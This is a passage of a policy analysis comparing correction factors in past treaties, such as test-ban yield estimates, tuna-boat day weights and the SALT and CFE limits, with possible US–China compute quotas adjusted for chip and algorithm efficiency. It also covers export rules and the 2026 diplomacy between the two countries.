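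This sounds small, but the scale is logarithmic. The United States kept its values of A and B secret, so suppose that B is 0.8 and the true difference between the sites is 0.35. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would then lead to these estimates:

| Bias correction used | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 411 |
| 0.1 | 308 |
| 0.2 | 231 |
| 0.35 | 150 |
| 0.4 | 130 |

A correction of 0.2 would make a legal test look like a serious violation, while a correction of 0.4 would let the Soviet Union test at 173 kilotons and appear to comply.

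The US government chose the correction by itself, averaging the results of several methods. Panels of seismologists repeatedly told it the figure was too low, and it raised the figure several times over a decade. Evernden and Marsh (1987) note that the United States had published enough of its own yields for anyone to calibrate the formula for Nevada. The Soviet Union had announced only a few of its yields, and the United States couldn't check those.

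To address this problem, the treaty required each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two calibration tests from each geologically distinct area. But this requirement would take effect only after ratification, and the Senate withheld its consent partly because of doubts about measuring Soviet yields. Many experts also questioned the value of yields that nobody could verify.

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment found little support for this. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons, but so did about as many American tests when analysts applied the same methods. Because estimates scatter around the true yield, about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will seem to exceed the limit. American officials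 usually quoted an uncertainty of a factor of two, so such a test could plausibly appear as anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. Seismologists had also calculated that the seven largest Soviet tests up to 1982 had almost identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect if the Soviet Union tested up to the limit and stopped there.

The American CORRTEX method measures a bomb's yield independently of seismic magnitude. Engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb, and the shock wave crushes it from the bottom up. The speed of the crushing gives the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. This requires foreign staff and equipment at the test site. In December 1987 the American and Soviet governments agreed to allow it for calibration, and in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site. Comparing these yields with the seismic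 magnitudes gave a direct check on the correction.

The experiment's success led to ratification in December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). The ratified treaty provides for data exchanges and for seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons.

Better data also showed that one correction per site was too simple. Ringdal (1989) compared Norwegian recordings with Soviet yields and found that the bias differed between the northeast and southwest of a single testing area at Semipalatinsk. *Multivariate Seismic Calibration for the Novaya Zemlya Test Site* (1992) reports that the American military research agency DARPA had by then obtained Soviet yields for more than 40 explosions at Novaya Zemlya, the other main site, and could compare them with earlier estimates.

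All these disputes were about how to read the instruments. The limit stayed at 150 kilotons for both countries, so a larger correction didn't entitle the Soviet Union to larger bombs.

### Tuna boats of different lengths

The Vessel Day Scheme applies to purse seiners, boats that surround a school of tuna with a net and close it at the bottom. According to a New Zealand Parliament document, its participants in June 2026 were Tokelau and the eight parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), including Papua New Guinea and Kiribati. Every year they set a total number of fishing days for their waters and divide it among themselves.

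A day's fishing by a large boat uses up more of this allowance. The rules in PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025) have three classes:

| Length of boat | Days deducted per day of fishing | Fishing days from an allowance of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| under 50 metres | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 50 to 80 metres | 1 | 1,000 |
| over 80 metres | 1.5 | 667 |

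Length is a crude measure of how much a boat can catch. An 80-metre boat with the same proportions as a 50-metre one has about four times the volume, but a day's fishing counts as one day for both. For a boat slightly longer than 80 metres it counts as one and a half days, so owners have a good reason to keep their boats just under 80 metres and improve them in other ways.

Boats can do this in many ways. The owner can fit larger wells, the tanks that hold the catch, so that the boat can stay out longer. The crew can set out more fish aggregating devices, which are floating objects that attract tuna, and attach radio beacons to find them again. The rules count time spent searching for fish as fishing, so a crew that searches less can catch more on each day it pays for.

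The rules' term for this is "effort creep". The parties receive a briefing on it every year and have committed to act if it harms the fishery, for example by restricting well size or the use of aggregating devices. The weights don't change automatically, but the parties can reduce the total number of days. If boats became 3 per cent more effective each year, the same number of days would amount to 34 per cent more fishing after a decade, and the parties would have to cut the number of days by a quarter to compensate.

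Compliance is fairly easy to check. A boat must transmit its position at least once an hour, and if it can't meet the reporting requirements, it must stow its gear and head for port. If a state exceeds its allowance, the excess is deducted from the following year's allowance. If the excess is 100 days or more, the deduction is 120 per cent of the excess.

The weights were probably easier to accept because they apply to boats rather than states. A party's share of the days stays the same whatever boats it licenses. The coastal states also control access to their own waters, so foreign fleets have to accept the weights to fish there.

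### More launchers for one side, more warheads for the other

SALT I had two parts, a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The interim agreement froze the number of launchers (silos on land and launch tubes on submarines) roughly where it stood in 1972. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the numbers:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
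|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launch tubes on submarines, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Total at the start | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Launch tubes on submarines, maximum | 710 | 950 |

To have more sea-based launchers than its starting level, a country had to scrap an equal number of older launchers. The Soviet Union thus had 38 per cent more launchers than the United States.

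The United States had advantages that the agreement didn't limit. It had more bombers, more nuclear weapons based close to Soviet territory and more missile warheads, according to *SALT Treaties*. It was also fitting its missiles with multiple warheads that could each hit a separate target (MIRVs). The higher Soviet numbers made some allowance for these advantages and for launchers the Soviet Union was already building. But the negotiators didn't work out how many launchers a bomber or an extra warhead was worth.

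The United States also had reason to accept the imbalance because a freeze stopped the gap from growing. It hadn't added any launchers since 1967, while the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 intercontinental missiles a year, according to Russian Life (2007). The agreement was also temporary, and the Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a five-year "holding action" that gave the two sides time to negotiate something more complete.

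American technology could offset the Soviet lead in missile numbers only while it stayed ahead. If every American missile carried three warheads and every Soviet missile one, the United States would have 5,130 warheads on its missiles and the Soviet Union 2,358. If the Soviet Union then did the same, it would have 7,074. The launcher limits that had seemed to compensate it for weaker technology would give it 38 per cent more warheads than the United States. The real Soviet potential was even greater, because many Soviet missiles were larger. *The Aftermath of SALT*, a commentary from the time, warned that the Soviet Union could replace its 313 heavy SS-9 missiles with a new type that carried nearly twice the payload.

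Senator Henry Jackson led the opposition in Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee questioned the American negotiators for over a month. Congress then approved the agreement but demanded, in an amendment, that future treaties give both countries roughly equal limits. The next agreement followed this principle. At Vladivostok in November 1974, the two leaders agreed on a limit of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads, according to the *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

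The new limits included bombers and multiple warheads, the main American advantages that SALT I had left out. Counting more kinds of weapon let negotiators avoid setting an exchange rate, although they still counted a large missile the same as a small one.

### Why every tank counted as one

NATO and the Warsaw Pact had already spent years trying to agree on a unit for measuring their armies. In talks that began in Vienna in 1973, they counted soldiers. The Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* (1986) explains that soldiers were easier to compare than tanks or aircraft, which vary widely. Even so, the two sides' figures for the Pact's troops differed by about 160,000.

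The CFE treaty of 1990 counted equipment without applying correction factors. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Letter of Transmittal*, each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Lippert (2024) points out in *Military Balancing for Future Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* that a tank from 1955 counted the same as one from 1990.

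Military analysts had much finer measures. Lussier (1990), in *Budgetary and Military Effects of a Treaty Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe*, used a US Army method to compare the two alliances for the Congressional Budget Office:

score of a unit = sum of (number of weapons × effectiveness × category weight)

Effectiveness compares a weapon with others of its type, based on its firepower, mobility and ability to survive an attack. The American M60A1 tank is the standard, with a score of 1, and the newer M1A1 scores 1.34. The category weight reflects how much each type of weapon contributes to the unit. In defence it is 94 for tanks, 99 for artillery and 30 for armoured personnel carriers. In a division with 150 M60A3s (1.11 each) and 150 M1s (1.31 each), the tanks' scores add up to 363, which is multiplied by 94 to give about 34,100 points. The division's other weapons bring the total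 to 122,305 points, or 94 per cent of a standard American armoured division.

By this method, 20,000 M1A1s are worth 26,800 M60A1s. A treaty could have given each alliance the same number of points and let it choose its own mix of weapons.

Lippert suggests that treaties usually use plain counts because counting requires few subjective judgements, while there is no generally accepted way to weigh military forces. One expert might give Russia's T-14 tank 105 points and another 125. Lippert writes as an analyst rather than a negotiator, but the American method had the weaknesses he describes. Its category weights came from the pooled opinions of military experts and depended on whether a unit was attacking or defending. The method also left out training and supplies. Lussier asks whether an American reservist is worth two Soviet reservists or one and a half, but does not answer. The latest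 public scores dated from 1979, and newer assessments used other methods or were secret.

NATO also had little to gain from weighting. It proposed equal numbers, which would have required the Pact to destroy about 40,000 tanks and NATO about 3,000. Lussier calculated that the alliances would then be about equal on the ground, while NATO would lead by 1.4 to 1 in the air because its aircraft were better. A limit in points would have let the Pact keep more aircraft than NATO to offset that lead.

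The Soviet Union had other reasons to accept equal numbers. Its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had already announced large unilateral cuts in December 1988. Lippert thinks he did this partly to help the Soviet economy, and that he wanted a treaty that would bind NATO to reductions as well.

Quality still came up in the negotiations when the parties argued over definitions. Krause's *Post-Helsinki Conventional Arms Control* (1991) mentions disputes about what counted as a tank and which aircraft to include, and a Pact attempt to treat offensive and defensive aircraft differently. The parties could use a definition to include or exclude a vehicle, but not to make one tank worth 1.34 others. Once they had settled the definitions, inspectors only had to identify and count the equipment. Inspections began as soon as the treaty took effect in July 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

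The disadvantage is that a state could replace an old tank with a much better one without using up any more of its quota. Krause warned that such modernisation could upset a balance that looked stable in 1990. Lippert now proposes a points system for a future agreement between NATO and Russia, with percentage adjustments for matters such as training, maintenance and morale:

total = equipment points × (1 + net equipment adjustment) + personnel × (1 + net personnel adjustment)

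An army of 100,000 soldiers with a net adjustment of 10 per cent for good training would count as 110,000. This system could support unequal trades, such as 1,500 tanks and 200 aircraft for Russia against 700 tanks and 400 aircraft for NATO. But the parties would have to agree on many of the judgements that the CFE treaty avoided, and Lippert concedes that the scoring would be highly subjective.

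### When do states accept a correction?

States accepted corrections for physical properties that outsiders could check, such as the rock under a test site, the length of a boat or, in the London Naval Treaty, the size of a cruiser's guns. If a quota corrected for training methods, a lab could get a better factor by performing badly in a test, which nobody could do with these physical properties. The closest thing to a correction for training methods is Lippert's adjustment for training and morale, which no treaty has adopted.

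States also accepted a correction more readily when it didn't change the balance between them. The Soviet Union and the United States had the same 150-kiloton limit whatever the bias correction was, and the boat weights leave each island state's share of fishing days unchanged. The cruiser exchange rate did affect a national quota, but political leaders had already settled the overall balance. By contrast, weighted scores for tanks and aircraft would have decided how much each alliance could keep, so every point would have mattered to both.

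Even when the correction was only for rock, the United States and the Soviet Union took 14 years from signing the treaty to hold a joint experiment. The Soviet Union had yield data that could settle the argument, but the data were of little use to the United States until its own staff could measure an explosion at Semipalatinsk. Both countries had a reason to allow this, since the United States wanted reliable yields and the Soviet Union could clear itself of the accusation of cheating. The limit worked reasonably well in the meantime, because both sides appear to have observed it while they argued about the formula.

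A state may also accept a smaller quota than its rival's without any formula, at least for a few years and while it leads in technology, as the United States did in SALT I. But its legislature may not accept this again. Any senator could see that 1,618 Soviet silos were more than 1,054 American ones, while judging the value of the American lead in warheads took expertise, and that value was likely to shrink.

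## Could the United States and China agree on adjustments for chips and algorithms?

American export rules are the closest thing today to national compute quotas. The US government wrote them without negotiating with the countries they affect. The rules show how officials can count compute by country, and China's response to one of them suggests what China might want from an agreement.

### Country quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

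In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three tiers, as described in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

| Tier | Countries | Imports of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies and chipmaking countries, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | no limit |
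| 2 | most of the world, including India, Switzerland and Yemen | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | normally none |

Every country in the second tier had the same cap, regardless of its size. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) converts this cap to about 50,000 H100s. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a country's cap could double if its government reached an agreement with the United States. A company that met strict security conditions could also get its own allocation, which rose to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. These chips didn't count against the country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The quotas therefore varied with how much the United States trusted a country or company,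 and took no account of how good anyone's training methods were.

Counting quotas in TPP let countries import Nvidia's H20 chips without using any of their quota. The H20's TPP fell below the threshold for controlled chips, even though the chip is very good at inference.

The cap was also fixed for three years, and the Bureau set no caps for the years after 2027. CSIS calculated that it would cover 50,000 H100s or 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which provide the same total peak speed. Leading developers use more compute every year, so a country at its cap would have fallen further behind them.

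These quotas never had a real test. Companies had 120 days to start complying, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The American law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from the industry and American partners and allies. The government formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

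### Half as many H200s for China

In January 2026 the Trump administration replaced a near-ban on selling Nvidia's H200 to China with a limit on volume. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) states the limit in TPP:

exports of a chip to China and Macau ≤ 50% of shipments of the same chip to American customers

Both sides of the formula cover the period from the chip's first sale in the United States to the date of the licence application. Only chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second qualify. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. In 2006 the same Bureau considered memory bandwidth too hard to define, but the new rule defines it in a few sentences.

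Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips for total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of their links to other chips. Inspectors under an agreement could use much the same procedure, although China is unlikely to accept tests that only American laboratories may run.

The limit applies to one product at a time, so it doesn't fix the ratio between the two countries' total compute. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the rule could allow 2 million H200s, which would increase China's compute, as estimated by ChinaTalk, by about 70 per cent.

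Actual sales were far smaller. American companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and by May the Bureau had approved more than 879,000 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). But in July the official in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

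China was partly responsible for this. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In August the Chinese government let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s, but it decided on imports case by case. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips and had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

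Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the third quarter, but had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data centres out of its next sales forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). At $25,000 per chip, roughly the price CSIS assumes for an H100, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, about a twentieth of the 2 million that the formula might have allowed.

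China's reluctance to import better chips weakens the case for offering them as compensation. China wants a domestic chip industry, and a Chinese company that buys an Nvidia H200 may not buy a Huawei Ascend. China could therefore prefer a larger quota that it can fill with its own chips.

The numerical limit also left officials a lot of discretion. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report that Kessler pushed staff to approve exports, sometimes over the objections of other agencies. A treaty partner would worry about the same discretion, because whoever interprets the count can change the result.

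In November the United States also restricted rented compute. Officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips to China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents, to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one. The rule thus attributes rented compute to the user's country, and negotiators of a quota agreement would have to decide whether to do the same.

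### Proposals to hold a ratio

Some Americans want to base limits on chip exports on the ratio of US to Chinese total compute. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposes allowing exports only while the United States has at least 10 times as much data-centre compute as China. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1, a little below the present one. They would also allow only chips no better than those China can mass-produce.

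A ratio rule determines how much the United States can sell:

room for exports = American compute ÷ required ratio − Chinese compute

Suppose the United States has 20 million H100-equivalents and requires a ratio of 8 to 1, which allows China 2.5 million. If China has 1.8 million, the low end of ChinaTalk's range, there is room for another 700,000. If it has 2.8 million, ChinaTalk's central estimate, it is already 300,000 over the limit and the United States would sell nothing.

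Moolenaar wants American intelligence agencies to estimate the ratio every year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that these agencies aren't set up for commercial intelligence of this kind. They also warn that a wrong estimate would lead the government to approve or block a year's orders by mistake, and that chips sold in error would stay in use for years.

The United States can run such a scheme without Chinese consent because it controls its own exports. But it can't control how many chips Huawei makes, and a ratio doesn't cap either country's total, since both totals can keep growing as long as the American one grows fast enough. A treaty would have to limit Chinese production too, and China would need a reason to accept that. A ratio of 10 to 1 gives it little reason, because that is roughly what China has now without a treaty.

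These policies also aim to preserve an American lead rather than establish parity, as an agreement between equals would. The Bureau's H200 rule is meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. The Biden administration wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. American officials have argued about how large the lead should be.

### Counting China's chips

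Chips suit a negotiated adjustment fairly well. Inspectors can identify a chip's type and test a sample, and its peak speed doesn't improve after it leaves the factory. An adjustment factor for the Ascend 910C would therefore need few revisions, except to account for better software.

Finding out how many chips a country has is harder. In 2025 the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips that year, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If all of them were 910Cs, Huawei's output would be between 152,000 and 608,000 H100-equivalents. The difference is about a sixth of ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese compute. Epoch AI's range for smuggled Nvidia chips is even wider, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

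These errors can be larger than the adjustment. If China had a quota of 1 million units and Ascends had a weight of 0.75, China could own Ascends equivalent to 1.33 million H100s, or 333,000 more than without the adjustment. The uncertainty about smuggled chips alone is about four times as large as this difference. The United States would therefore gain more from counting chips reliably than from setting the weight precisely.

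Access to Chinese factories and data centres would narrow these ranges, because inspectors could compare production records with the chips they find. Chips already in use would remain a problem, since analysts would need to know how many old chips still work as well as how many new ones arrive. DeepSeek, for example, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the stricter controls of 2023, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan.

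### When transparency weakens the side that allows it

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) offer a general explanation for the shortage of such agreements in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Rivals could save money by limiting their weapons together, but each has to see enough of the other's arsenal to detect cheating. What it sees may also help it to threaten or attack the other side. A deal is possible only if this condition holds for both:

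transparency needed to detect cheating ≤ transparency a state can safely allow

One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors who could confirm that Iraq had disarmed could also learn things that would help its enemies.

The condition may well hold for large clusters of chips. Satellites can already find most undisguised sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors can count chips without seeing what runs on them. But a full list of sites would help an enemy plan sabotage. Performance tests could also expose the Ascend chips' bottlenecks. If memory turned out to be the main one, the United States would know which exports to restrict further. American leaders might even conclude from a low count that China was too far behind for them to need a deal.

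The condition probably fails for training methods, because proving a lab's advantage would largely mean revealing it. If American labs showed their methods to Chinese inspectors, Chinese labs could copy the methods within months and keep using them after China left the agreement. By contrast, a state can give inspectors access to its chips without giving the chips away.

A lab could reveal less by disclosing only what its model can do and how many FLOP its training took. This would still help rivals, because they would learn that the result is possible with that much compute. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall after someone demonstrates it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads.

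An AI system could loosen this constraint by inspecting both sides' methods and publishing only the efficiency multiplier, but both countries would have to trust it with their labs' most valuable secrets.

### What each side would gain by looking strong or weak

If countries with weaker chips or algorithms get larger quotas, each country has a reason to understate its own capability. China would say that its Huawei Ascend chips do little work per quota unit and that its algorithms lag far behind, while the United States would say that Ascend chips work well and that its own labs have no great advantage in algorithms.

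Outside the negotiations, their interests are often the opposite. Huawei needs to convince customers that its chips are good. Chinese labs attract users and investors by showing that they can build good models cheaply, and if Chinese companies do well without American chips, China can argue that export controls don't work. American labs sell their models as the best in the world. An American official who defends the controls has a reason to give a low estimate of Huawei's output, while someone who wants to sell more Nvidia chips has a reason to give a high one.

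The agreement's rules also affect how many chips a country wants to declare. If quotas rise with the number of chips each country already has, China gains by declaring more chips, including smuggled ones. If it must give up all chips above a fixed cap, it gains by hiding some. The two countries could reduce this problem by setting quotas before either declares its chips, although each would still want to hide any chips above its quota.

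An adjustment for algorithms would also reward states for claiming that their algorithms are weak, which is hard to prove. An AI lab can show that it has an efficient method by training a good model with little compute, but it can't prove that it has no better method in reserve. This problem is smaller for chips, because a laboratory can measure their peak speed and memory bandwidth.

### Four possible deals

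The parties could combine several of these deals, since some limit the total amount of compute and others limit single training runs.

| Deal | What each side must reveal | Main inequality that remains | When it needs revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit with a negotiated national ratio | number and types of chips | whatever the ratio leaves | when the balance no longer suits one side |
| Fixed table of chip factors | number of chips and samples of each type | training methods | when new chips appear |
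| Periodic adjustment for algorithms | training methods or honest test results | errors in the multiplier | within months |
| Uniform limit with a safety margin | FLOP used in large training runs | training methods | when progress uses up the margin |

**A negotiated ratio.** The parties could count everything in H100-equivalents and bargain over how many each side gets. They would not have to agree on why the numbers differ, so one government could describe a larger Chinese quota as compensation for worse chips and the other could describe it as recognition of China's population. In the earlier example, the United States gets 2.5 times as much effective compute in training from each unit as China. With that figure, different ratios have these effects:

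| American quota : Chinese quota | American advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 10 : 1 | 25 |
| 3 : 1 | 7.5 |
| 1 : 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 : 2.5 | 1 |

If the present ratio is 9 to 1, any ratio between that and 1 to 2.5 would improve China's relative position and still leave the United States ahead. A bargain is therefore conceivable, but each side must also prefer it to waiting. McGuire expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia in 2027, which gives the United States a reason to wait. China has a reason to wait if it expects Huawei to do better than McGuire predicts.

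The ratio is also easy for critics to understand. After SALT I, Congress demanded roughly equal limits in future treaties, and it might react the same way to a deal that gave China the larger number. Chinese leaders would face a similar difficulty with a 3 to 1 ratio.

**A table of chip factors** would correct for the difference in utilisation between Ascends and Nvidia chips, a factor of about 1.3 in the example. The test procedure from the H200 rule could supply the physical data, but negotiators would still have to choose the weights, and they would face a new dispute with each generation of chips. Huawei and Nvidia both release new chips almost every year, so the parties would need a default, such as counting a new chip by its peak speed until they agree on a weight. That default would favour the side with the better software, which would then have little reason to agree to a different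 weight.

The factors would be more acceptable if they applied to chips rather than countries, like the weights for tuna boats. A Chinese company with Nvidia chips would then count them at the Nvidia weight. But almost all Ascend chips are in China, so a lower weight for them would obviously help China.

**A periodic adjustment for algorithms** comes closest to equal capability in principle, but it is the least likely of the four options to be agreed. It requires the most secret information and creates the ratchet effect. It would also react too slowly if a Chinese lab copied the American methods soon after a review. American negotiators would foresee this and insist on a smaller adjustment or none.

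**A uniform limit with a safety margin.** For a ceiling on single training runs, the parties could avoid measuring each other's methods by assuming that everyone has, or will soon have, the best ones:

limit = D ÷ (best efficiency × expected progress before the next review)

As before, suppose that the dangerous level, D, is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with China's present methods and that American methods are twice as efficient. The parties review the limit every two years. If methods improve by 3× a year, they become 9 times as efficient between reviews, and the limit is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If they improve by 10× a year, the limit is 10²³ FLOP. The parties would have to agree on a cautious guess about D and the pace of progress, but neither would have to reveal how good its own methods are.

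The drawback is a low limit, which prevents many harmless projects as well as dangerous ones and is harder to enforce. In Sytsma's model, falling costs steadily increase the number of actors for whom a capability is worth acquiring. A limit that two governments can enforce on a few large labs today may later have to apply to many smaller labs in other countries.

A ceiling on training runs also leaves the American lead in inference intact. If China's main concern is American power rather than a dangerous training run, it would want a national ratio as well.

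### Diplomacy after the September summit

The public talks have not addressed any of these questions. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, under their trade consultation mechanism and during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met that month, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opportunity for narrower cooperation on the worst risks.

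The summit produced the dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House also said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but three days after the announcement the Chinese foreign ministry was still calling it AI.

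On that occasion its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China was willing to continue the dialogue on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). When a journalist asked whether the bilateral dialogue was closer to the American model and marked a shift in China's position, Guo answered that China had consistently favoured the UN, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

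These statements are general and don't set out a position on quotas. Still, a treaty that gave the United States 10 times as much compute as China would be hard to describe as fair and reciprocal. Talks through the UN would also bring in states with few chips, which might prefer quotas based on population or need.

In November the two countries moved further apart on chips but kept talking. The United States published its rule on rented compute on the 15th. The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered a question about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She called AI the common wealth of humanity and said that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to a Chinese news report, 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). She also said that China was in contact with the United States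 about another possible summit, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026).
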